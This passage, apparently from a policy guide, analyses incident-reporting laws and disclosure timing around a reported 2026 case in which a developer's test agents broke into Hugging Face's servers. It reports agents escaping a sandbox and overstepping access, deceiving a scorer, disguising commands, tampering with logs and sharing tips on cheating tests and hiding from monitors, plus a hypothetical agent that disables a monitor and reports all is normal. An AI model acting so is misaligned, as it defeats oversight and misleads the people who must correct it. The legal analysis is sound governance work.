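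| NIS2, Article 23 | In force through national laws | A significant incident at a covered service | 24 hours from awareness, with more at 72 hours | National cybersecurity team or authority | At first, only whether malice or effects abroad are suspected | Set nationally; for the most important companies, the ceiling must be at least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| US Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | In force since December 2023 | A material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Four business days from deciding that it is material | The public, through the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Nature, scope, timing and material impact | No fixed sum; the SEC can sue |
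| CIRCIA | Awaiting a final rule | A substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure company | 72 hours from reasonable belief | CISA | Details left to the final rule | Subpoena, then court action |

Only California's law is already in force among the three state laws. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July. Illinois delayed two of its main duties, publishing a safety framework and hiring an independent auditor, until 2028. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final Act, sets no such delay for incident reports. Illinois Senate Democrats' statement on the signing, *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic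 risks*, confirms the deadlines and recipients for those reports.

The state laws require every frontier developer to report, but the penalties for not reporting apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up with a very large model and little revenue would have to report but would face no fine under these laws if it didn't.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

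The copy of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI legislation, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
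- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

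Three of the four kinds of incident require harm that has already happened. Only the last kind can oblige a company to warn the state before anyone is harmed, and it has the most conditions.

### Thefts and deceptions that nobody has to report

Suppose the contractor's account in the earlier example had sent out the whole model, and the company learned a day later that the thief worked for a foreign government. The company would probably not have to report the theft under any of the three state laws. The theft doesn't qualify as the first kind, because nobody has died or been injured, or as the second or fourth, because a person stole the weights and the model did nothing. If the stolen copy later helped to injure somebody, the duty to report would begin when the company found out, so the state would be warned only after the harm.

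The 24-hour rule in SB 53 does not fill this gap, because it applies only when a *critical safety incident* poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft becomes a critical safety incident only once it has hurt someone. If a company learned that a thief was about to use its model to attack a hospital, the rule would not require it to call the police, though it would have every moral reason to do so and perhaps duties under other laws.

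SB 53's whistleblower provisions define a critical safety incident more widely, to include a theft of weights that causes damage to or loss of property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not create a duty to report.

A model that copies its own weights out is a harder case. It has evaded its developer's control, which is one of the three routes to a catastrophic risk, and the law counts intangible property toward the loss. If the weights were worth more than $1 billion, a regulator might argue that the developer had suffered a qualifying loss. The developer could answer that it still has the original and has lost only some market value, and the law excludes falls in the value of a company's shares.

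As an example of a deceptive model, suppose an agent fixing software quietly switches off a monitor because it slows the work down, then reports that everything is running normally. Staff catch it an hour later. The agent has deceived its developer and subverted its monitoring outside a test of deception, so the company must report the episode only if it demonstrates a materially higher risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The company makes that judgement itself, and its lawyers could honestly conclude that one disabled monitor doesn't demonstrate such a risk, even though many safety researchers would want to hear about the agent.

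Arnold and Llerena object that the laws make reporting conditional on finding both that an event involved deception and that it points to a greater danger, when officials often need a report before anyone can tell. Arnold and Llerena would have developers report the theft of a model or a loss of control even when no harm has followed, as well as events that reveal unexpected abilities or a security failure.

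Even when no report is due, other parts of SB 53 apply. A large developer must publish a framework for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, and it can be fined for not following it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It may not make materially misleading statements about such risks. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so Hugging Face could have filed a report about OpenAI's agents whether or not OpenAI had to.

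### Did California law require OpenAI to report the July intrusion?

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, concluded that it arguably did not. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. They divided that category into three elements and found uncertainty in each.

Arnold and Llerena thought the models may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the models might just have been using every available means to finish the task, and it was not yet public whether they had tried to hide their actions. Arnold and Llerena found it easier to argue that the intrusion fell outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to produce deception or an attack on a real company.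 They considered the last element the hardest to satisfy. Almost any gain in ability makes a model more dangerous, and an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of a catastrophe.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reaches the same conclusion for a different reason, stating that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, so a hacking test in which a model unexpectedly deceives its developer would not be exempt. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better. KQED's reading would also let a developer avoid reporting almost anything that happened during a test.

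The argument that OpenAI had to report became stronger in August, when METR and Redwood published their review. The agents wrote messages about deceiving the scorer and tried to disguise commands and tamper with logs, which removes much of the doubt about whether they hid their actions. A test's scorer may not be a "control" in the law's sense, but logs clearly serve monitoring. About 700 agents had also joined a cyberattack that no human had ordered or supervised. The law lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one of the routes to catastrophe, so someone could reasonably argue that the intrusion demonstrated a materially higher risk of a worse attack.

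The state sided with OpenAI. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office administers the law, so his view carries weight, but it would not bind a court, and he spoke 16 days before OpenAI's detailed report appeared. OpenAI had a reasonable case for not filing on the evidence available in July, but the evidence available by September makes the question less clear-cut than the hearing suggested.

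If the duty did apply, the deadline was 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident. If the New York and Illinois laws had been in force, their 72-hour deadlines would have fallen on 23 July. Hugging Face had no duty under any of the three laws unless it had itself trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and the incident pertained to that model.

The case has prompted criticism of the law. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants a tougher version of a statute it once opposed. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the statute, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong. By September, he was saying that the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). California's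 attorney general has since sued OpenAI over its safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

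- a death, or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act sets no number of days. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, fills in deadlines according to the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
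- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights or a model's copying itself out
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The clock starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The company updates its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

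The Code is the only one of these documents that names stolen weights and calls for a report before anyone is hurt. Its legal footing is weaker than its wording suggests, because the Code is a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act, and the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches or weights. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that a quiet theft was not a serious incident because it harmed nobody's health, rights or property. A signatory that made the same argument would have to explain why it had agreed to the five-day deadline.

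OpenAI's five days, counted from 20 July, would have ended on 25 July. The intrusion looks like the sort of cyberattack the Code describes, and the duty had applied for almost a year. But the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August, when it gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Hugging Face would have had no duty under Article 55 for an attack by another company's model.

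### The EU inquiries, and whether the Act covers testing

By mid-October the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's intrusions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office sent them after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

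The Commission may next open formal investigations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that it could do so that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the intrusions had affected any organisation based in the EU. Officially, it says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests* points out that a request for information is not a finding against anyone.

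Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a first test of that question. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. On this reading, a company that experiments on an unreleased model has no obligations to the AI Office, even when the experiment goes wrong.

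The exemption most naturally covers OpenAI's more capable model, because it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and if OpenAI had already put Sol on the EU market, later tests of it were not tests "before" release. The same distinction would apply to the models in Anthropic's incidents, one of which was an internal prototype.

Article 2(8) also has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, for its intended purpose, so the agents' escape from a laboratory does not fit easily. People familiar with the Commission's thinking gave Bloomberg a more promising argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. A provider of a model already on the market has continuing duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, and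 the Commission could say that careless testing breached them.

This seems the better reading for a company that tests a released model alongside an unreleased one, because otherwise a provider could escape the duty by adding a prototype to the experiment. For an incident involving only an unreleased model, the exemption is hard to avoid without changing the law. The exemption covers only the AI Act, so research must still comply with the rest of EU law, including data protection.

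### Personal data, essential services and listed companies

Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the organisation that controls the compromised personal data must report the breach. For the July intrusion, that was mainly Hugging Face. The agents had read technical data about search queries and five customer datasets. If any of this related to identifiable people in the EU, and the breach was likely to put them at risk, Hugging Face had 72 hours to notify the regulator after becoming aware of it. The deadline was 16 July, the day Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion, if it became aware on 13 July, or 14 July if it became aware on 11 July, the earlier of the two reported detection dates.

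OpenAI would have had its own duty to notify under GDPR if the 956 secrets its agents read on 19 July, or anything else on its network, exposed personal data. It also had to decide what to do with any personal data its agents had brought back from Hugging Face, because storing that data as evidence counts as using it.

Stolen weights may be personal data too. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. If a thief could extract people's details from the weights, the theft could require a GDPR notice even though it requires none in California.

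NIS2, an EU directive on cybersecurity, covers listed kinds of service, including cloud computing and data centres, but does not list AI development itself. A company that rents out computing power or hosts other people's software may count as a cloud provider. A 2024 regulation defines which incidents are significant for cloud providers and several other digital services, and the theft of trade secrets is one of them. Hugging Face lost four private code repositories, so if NIS2 covers it, an early warning was probably due within 24 hours of when it became aware of the loss. Whether OpenAI had to give a warning depends on whether NIS2 covers its services and whether the damage to its own network was serious enough. A developer that hosts its models for customers and loses their weights should check NIS2 first, because it has the shortest deadline and does not depend on injury.

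The US securities rule applies only to companies with publicly traded shares. Google's parent and Meta have them, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face did in July 2026. A listed company would have to file after a theft of weights if a reasonable investor would consider the theft important, though the company could decide that one stolen model among many was not. Misbehaviour fits the rule less well, because the rule covers unauthorised events that endanger the company's *own* systems or information. If a listed developer's agent broke into another company but left the developer's own systems and information intact, the developer might face a material lawsuit without having had a "cybersecurity incident".

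CIRCIA is a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure companies. It leaves CISA to define those companies, and the details of a report, in a rule. CISA published a draft in April 2024, then moved its target for the final version from October 2025 to May 2026, and the rule does not appear to have taken effect. The draft would cover many technology companies because of their size alone, so OpenAI might well have had to report within 72 hours. Whether Hugging Face had to report would have depended on its size and on which services it provides to government.

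None of these rules clearly required OpenAI to tell a US authority about the July intrusion. But according to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies.

### When does a company count as aware?

The GDPR's 72 hours start when a company is reasonably certain that a personal data breach has occurred. California's deadline runs from "discovering" a critical safety incident, but the law does not define "discovering". A company could therefore claim that it had not discovered an incident until its lawyers decided that the event qualified as one.

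New York closed most of that gap. Under the final text (New York State Senate, 2026), the 72 hours start when a company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. Illinois uses only the second test. A company in either state therefore cannot extend its deadline by postponing a determination, because the clock starts once it has those facts.

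This could have mattered in July. OpenAI's on-call staff had known about the message board since 27 June, and on 5 July its responders found that agents had taken over a server and given themselves an administrator account. If New York's law had been in force, and if these facts together had been enough for a reasonable belief that the models had deceived OpenAI in a seriously dangerous way, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both assumptions are debatable, the second more so. But a regulator may add together what each team knew, which is a risk for a company whose teams do not talk to each other.

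Under the securities rule, the four days start when the company decides that an incident is material, which can be well after it discovers the incident. To prevent stalling, the rule requires the company to make that decision "without unreasonable delay".

From the first hour, responders can keep a single list of possible deadlines, with the earliest time each might start to run. For OpenAI on 20 July, the list would have had 21 July for a 24-hour rule, 23 July for a 72-hour rule, 25 July for the Code of Practice and 4 August for California. Lawyers could then cross off the rules that did not apply. Establishing which rules apply before counting uses up the time allowed under the shortest deadlines.

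### A short notice before the facts are in

A company cannot finish an investigation in 24 or 72 hours, and the rules do not require it to. Under the GDPR, a company may supply information in phases and must explain any delay past 72 hours. NIS2's early warning needs to state little more than whether the incident may have been malicious and whether it may affect other countries. A fuller notification is due at 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. All three state laws initially require only a short, plain statement and allow a developer to amend its report.

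The first notice can therefore go out while staff are still copying memory and searching logs. It could read: "On 20 July we found evidence that models under test had entered another company's servers. We have stopped the tests and told the company. We do not yet know what the models took or whether they entered other systems." This notice would take perhaps half an hour to write and requires no forensic result beyond the one that prompted it.

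Someone who is not running the containment should write the legal notice, so that one person doesn't have to handle both the incident and the deadline. The only evidence work that staff need to do before the notice is to stop automatic deletion, which takes minutes, because a regulator will often ask about records first.

A first notice to a regulator should not suggest that the findings are complete. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A statement that admits uncertainty is much easier to defend under that test than a confident reassurance that later proves wrong.

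Notifying an authority does not make the incident public. All three state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, and California's emergency office will publish only anonymous totals, starting in January 2027. A company worried about alerting a thief therefore has little reason to delay the notice, provided it uses a system the thief cannot read.

### When the police want silence

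Investigators may ask a company to keep quiet while they trace stolen weights or prepare to seize a server. In most cases, investigators can delay public disclosure but not the confidential report to a regulator.

The securities rule has a formal exception for delay because the report it requires is public. If the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and tells the SEC so in writing, the company may wait up to 30 days. An informal request from a detective is not enough. The Attorney General can extend the delay by another 30 days, and in extraordinary national security cases by a further 60. A company has to ask through the FBI as soon as it decides that the incident is material, because the Attorney General must act within the same four business days.

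The GDPR separately requires a company to tell the people affected, without undue delay, when a breach is likely to put them at high risk. The European Data Protection Board accepts that a company may delay that message if the police advise that it would harm an investigation. The 72-hour notice to the data protection authority is still due.

A request for silence should also be limited in scope. Keeping the theft out of the news for a week might help to recover the weights, but a company whose passwords were stored alongside them would remain exposed if nobody told it. Responders should therefore ask the police specifically whether they may warn that company in private.

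### Is 24 hours better than 72, or 15 days?

A stricter system would require developers to notify the government of every serious incident within 24 hours. The argument for it is that these incidents unfold quickly. A terabyte of weights can leave a data centre in 13 minutes, and agents went from their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrative access in under 13 hours. A government notified after 15 days can learn from the incident but do little about it.

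A central office could also connect reports that look unrelated. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had each sent it a few lines within a day of discovering that agents had taken over their servers, an official might have noticed the resemblance by 14 July, before the agents read OpenAI's 956 secrets. The office would have needed someone on duty who understood both reports. Arnold and Llerena warn that reports could otherwise sit in a state agency with limited authority, while companies bear the cost and the public benefits little.

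Notices sent early to meet a short deadline are often wrong, and too many of them make the important ones harder to find. If a 24-hour clock started at every serious alert, and one alert in 50 was real, the government would receive 49 mistaken notices for each useful one. Starting the clock only when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred removes most of these. A very short deadline could also discourage staff from writing down their suspicions, which would be worse than a late report.

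Arnold and Llerena would keep rapid reporting for a small group of the most severe incidents and allow more time for many others, including the Hugging Face intrusion. Where a quick report would interfere with the response, they suggest that the company send a minimal notice first and a thorough account after it has resolved the incident.

That structure is sound, but it seems to allow too much time for reporting an intrusion. When an agent has entered another organisation's systems, the developer does not know how many other victims there are. OpenAI later found four more accounts that its agents had entered on other services. A government told within a day could warn companies the developer has not thought of. When weights have left the company or an agent has entered somebody else's systems, a sensible rule might require a brief notice within 24 hours, a fuller report at 72 hours, and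 an explanation of the causes a month or two later. NIS2 already requires something similar of cloud providers.

The length of the deadline would have made little difference to OpenAI in July, though. It published its findings on 21 July, one day after making the connection, which would have easily met a 72-hour deadline and roughly met a 24-hour one. Anthropic had found its three July cases by Friday 24 July and notified the organisations on Monday, so a 24-hour rule would have required it to notify the government by Saturday. The larger gap in the law was that no US rule clearly required either company to notify anyone in government. Extending California's trigger to cover stolen weights and unauthorised intrusions would probably achieve more than cutting the state's 15-day deadline to one day.

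At the federal level, developers have so far made voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed a set of them called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. None of these steps sets a deadline for reporting an incident. The January standards could still include one, and a 24-hour notice would fit well there, because a voluntary commitment can cover stolen weights without three legislatures first having to amend their definitions.

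## When should the company tell those affected, other labs and the public?

The law dictates when the company must tell some authorities about an incident, but mostly lets it choose when to warn anyone else. It makes sense to first warn those who can still prevent the most harm. For example, an organisation whose servers an AI agent has entered can change its passwords immediately, while most of the public can do nothing.

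### Who should hear first

| Audience | What it can do with the news | What early notice risks | When to tell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations being harmed | Replace passwords, close accounts, save logs | A false alarm, or an intruder who is reading their email | At once, by phone |
| Makers of flawed software | Write a fix | Somebody leaks the flaw before the fix is ready | The day staff identify the flaw |
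| Government | Connect similar reports, warn others, pursue a thief | Officials act on facts that later change | Within a day |
| Other labs | Search their own records, pause similar tests | A leak | Within a day or two |
| Customers | Replace keys, prepare for a withdrawal | The news becomes public | When they have something to do, or just before the public |
| Everyone | Search logs, question the company's account | A thief hides, attackers look for the flaw, the first account is wrong | Once the company has stopped the model and warned the victims it knows of |

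The company can tell these groups within minutes of one another, without waiting for replies. The order matters when it has too few people to make every call at once, or when telling one group might alert a thief before another group has had time to act.

An affected organisation needs to know when the intrusion happened, which network addresses it came from and which accounts it involved, so that its staff can search their own logs. The explanation of why the model did it can wait. Even a day's delay in warning the organisation can matter, since somebody was reading Uber's data the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials. If a warning turns out to be mistaken, the recipient loses a few hours to checking.

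Getting the victim to believe the warning is harder, because an unexpected email about an AI breaking into your server looks like a scam. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations in its July cases. It helps to phone and give a name the recipient can check through the company's public switchboard. The caller can also offer help. By 21 July, OpenAI had brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work.

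Other labs that are told about a model's misbehaviour can look for it in their own tests. After a theft, a warning may help them stop a second one. In the earlier example, the contractor whose account sent out the weights might also have accounts at two competitors, which could close them that night if the company called.

Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each company told in confidence has a 2% chance of leaking the news, the risk of a leak is about 10% after telling five other labs and about 55% after telling 40 business customers. A company should therefore have its public statement ready before it writes to many customers.

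After a theft, the company may have to delay a public announcement until the hosting provider has frozen the stolen files on a rented server. Keeping quiet doesn't protect anything if the thief has already posted the files online.

### Letting the details wait for a fix

Publishing a flaw in widely used software before a fix exists helps attackers as well as users. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately, the maker writes a fix, and they publish the details when users can install it. The finder usually sets a deadline so that the maker cannot delay the fix indefinitely. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

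OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* follows the same approach. Staff prefer to report flaws to the maker's security address or through a private channel, and by default they avoid public bug trackers. In its 21 July statement, OpenAI mentioned a previously unknown flaw in software that supplies packages to its test machines, but did not name the maker. A week later it named the product, JFrog's Artifactory. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that JFrog had confirmed a fix by then.

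Even the vague description carried some risk, because few products do that job and a skilled attacker could have started examining them. OpenAI could have written "a flaw in third-party software" without leaving out anything readers needed that day.

Coordinated disclosure works best when only the finder knows about the flaw. In July, hundreds of agents had been sharing methods of attack, and some had put files on public websites, so OpenAI could not rule out that others had the methods too. In such a case, seven days is a better guide than 90 for when to disclose. If the fix is not ready by then, the software's maker can keep the details of the flaw private and still tell users how to protect themselves, for example by disconnecting the software from the internet.

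The AI company should warn victims without waiting to fix the flaw that let its agent out of a test. Only the technical details of the flaw need to wait for the fix, because a victim whose password was stolen can change it without knowing how the agent got out.

### Speed and delay in the incidents of 2026

Early disclosure lets victims change their passwords and others search their logs. But an early public statement may warn a thief, point attackers to an unfixed flaw or turn out to be wrong. The events of July give some support both to disclosing early and to waiting.

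Hugging Face published a post about the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had already shut the intruder out, so the post gave the intruder little it could use. Hugging Face wrote that it did not know which model was responsible, and suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both suggestions were wrong, as the attacker was a developer's own model in a test with safeguards switched off. The mistake did no harm, because the advice to replace access tokens was the same whoever the attacker was.

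OpenAI's announcement of 21 July helped other developers more than it helped Hugging Face, which already knew. The announcement prompted Anthropic to begin its own search two days later, and that search exposed intrusions by OpenAI's and Meta's models. If OpenAI had said nothing until it finished its full report on 26 August, Anthropic might have started its search five weeks later than it did.

Others may not act on an announcement. The unauthorised actions in AISI's tests began around 25 July, four days after OpenAI had described what agents with internet access could do. AISI had good reasons for its test design, but it evidently didn't respond to the news by cutting off internet access or stopping the tests.

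Disclosing quickly also led to errors. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic's first search missed the January run partly because the company was hurrying to disclose. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July and amended it two days later to clarify that agents had not compromised Modal, a cloud company, but had used a program that one of Modal's customers had left open to the internet. Waiting a day for Modal to check the passage would probably have avoided the confusion, and Hugging Face's users did not need Modal's name to protect themselves.

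Disclosure could alert a misbehaving agent, just as it could alert an intruder. In a separate incident that began in May, OpenAI's agents were using a German website as a message board. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that when the site's moderator began deleting the agents' pages in June, the agents noticed and created backups. An agent that can browse the web could also read a press statement about itself. To prevent it from reacting, a developer can stop its agents before publishing. That usually takes hours, whereas a company chasing a thief may have a good reason to wait for days.

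### The 2023 intrusion that OpenAI kept quiet

Early in 2023, somebody got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The intruder did not reach the systems where the company built and stored its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting that April and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI.

The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff meeting. According to its sources, the executives saw no need to announce it because the intruder had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the intrusion a threat to national security.

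OpenAI's silence towards customers was defensible because they could not have acted on the news. Not telling the FBI is harder to justify, since it was better placed than OpenAI to judge whether a foreign government was involved. Other labs could have searched their own messages for the same intruder. OpenAI could have told the FBI and the other labs in private calls and still decided against a press release.

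### How OpenAI's account of the 2026 incidents grew

Three years later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion one day after discovering its own role in it, then came under pressure to say more. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before, and that the company was promising a technical report but had given no date. The next day, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Delangue said he had asked OpenAI to release the details so that others could study them, and to provide $100 million of computing power for building defences.

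The public learned the rest in stages, and from September onwards much of it came from outsiders.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test | OpenAI |
| 28 July | The software with the flaw, and four accounts that agents had entered on other services | OpenAI |
| 26 August | The full technical account, including the messages and forbidden internet access of May and the alert of 27 June | OpenAI |
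| 4 September | Agents had filled a German wiki with messages since May | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| By 10 September | Likely agent messages on at least 14 websites | Volunteers |
| 16 September | Six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour | OpenAI |
| 16 November | OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | California's attorney general, citing OpenAI |

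Some growth was unavoidable, because investigators were still tracing the agents' actions in July and nobody could have written the August report then. OpenAI also handled its 28 July correction well. It dated the update, put it above the original text and left that text in place, so readers could see what had changed. Hugging Face changed the passage about Modal more quietly, according to Forlini.

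OpenAI's handling of the wiki is harder to defend. Seetharaman and Satter reported that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers. The agents had used it for about two months to swap advice on cheating on tests and hiding from human monitors. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people said some inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in that report.

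That last point is only partly convincing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* does describe how agents used exposed Hugging Face accounts in May to set up a relay to the internet, though the company considered this unconnected with the intrusion. The use of Hugging Face accounts gave OpenAI a reason to include it. But a reader who saw May's events described in detail in the August report could easily have assumed that nothing similar had happened elsewhere.

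OpenAI then confirmed the incident and said it had treated the wiki as misalignment, meaning misbehaviour by its models, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face intrusion under a security playbook. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* considers this a real distinction, and notes that the wiki doesn't fit cleanly into any category in the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing incidents in order of their effect on outsiders, with "spam-like activity" lower on the list.

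That is a reasonable way to ration investigators' time, but telling a website's owner takes a few minutes. A moderator had been deleting the agents' pages since June, apparently without knowing who was behind them. OpenAI could have written to the site as soon as it recognised its agents there, and decided later whether to tell the public.

Publicity also brought in help. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who traced likely agent messages to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not link most of the new sites to any company. OpenAI could have checked the list much faster because it had its own agents' transcripts, while the volunteers had only the messages.

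On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme for disclosing such cases, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. The scheme could prevent another long silence like the one over the wiki, but OpenAI still decides which cases to publish.

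### What a first statement should leave open

OpenAI's July statement described the main event correctly, but it was more definite than necessary about the models' motive, the "pre-release" model and who had discovered the intrusion. All three points later needed correcting or caused a dispute.

The statement also explained how OpenAI's models could help defenders and invited them to apply for access. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company can leave advertising for its security products out of an incident disclosure and publish it in a different week.

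In the first few days, a company rarely knows:

- how many organisations the incident affected
- when it began
- which models took part
- why they did it
- whether it is over

A company can admit what it doesn't yet know and still publish a useful statement. A first public statement might read: "Models we were testing broke into another company's servers. We have stopped the tests. We know of one affected company and are looking for others. We do not yet know when this began or why it happened. If your logs show traffic from the addresses below since 1 May, please call us. We will publish an update on Friday." The addresses and the date let outsiders help find other affected companies. If the date is a wrong guess, the only effect is that they search too much or too little.

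Naming a day for the next update is better than promising a report "in the coming weeks". OpenAI's report appeared 36 days after its first statement. That was reasonable for a document of that length, but for much of that time nobody outside the company knew whether to expect it in a week or three months. A short update on the promised day is worth publishing even if it adds little.

The company should also give each audience the same facts, apart from details that could help an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, asked in September whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. Officials share what companies tell them, so a difference between two accounts will look deliberate.

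### Sharing between labs

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in 2026 included Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and dangerous capabilities, including the ability to act autonomously. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, and the Forum designed the legal arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with competition law.

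The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, recommends separating three activities: continuous information sharing, formal reports to an authority after a defined event, and the response to the incident itself. The Forum is concerned that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties or lawsuits, or gives competitors an advantage. It therefore advises governments not to let participation in a sharing scheme trigger a duty to report.

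The Forum also wants reportable incidents defined narrowly, with near misses and early warning signs reported voluntarily. It asks for reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, but a short first notice does not need that analysis.

The Forum's members have relevant experience, but they also have an interest in this advice because wider reporting duties would fall on them. Part of the advice is still sound. A lab that finds a new way past its own model's safeguards should be able to warn competitors the same day, without first asking its lawyers whether the warning triggers a legal reporting deadline. But the protection should cover only the act of sharing. If the law requires the lab to report the underlying event, warning competitors should not excuse it from telling the government. Otherwise, the companies could all know of a serious danger that nobody had reported to the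 authorities.

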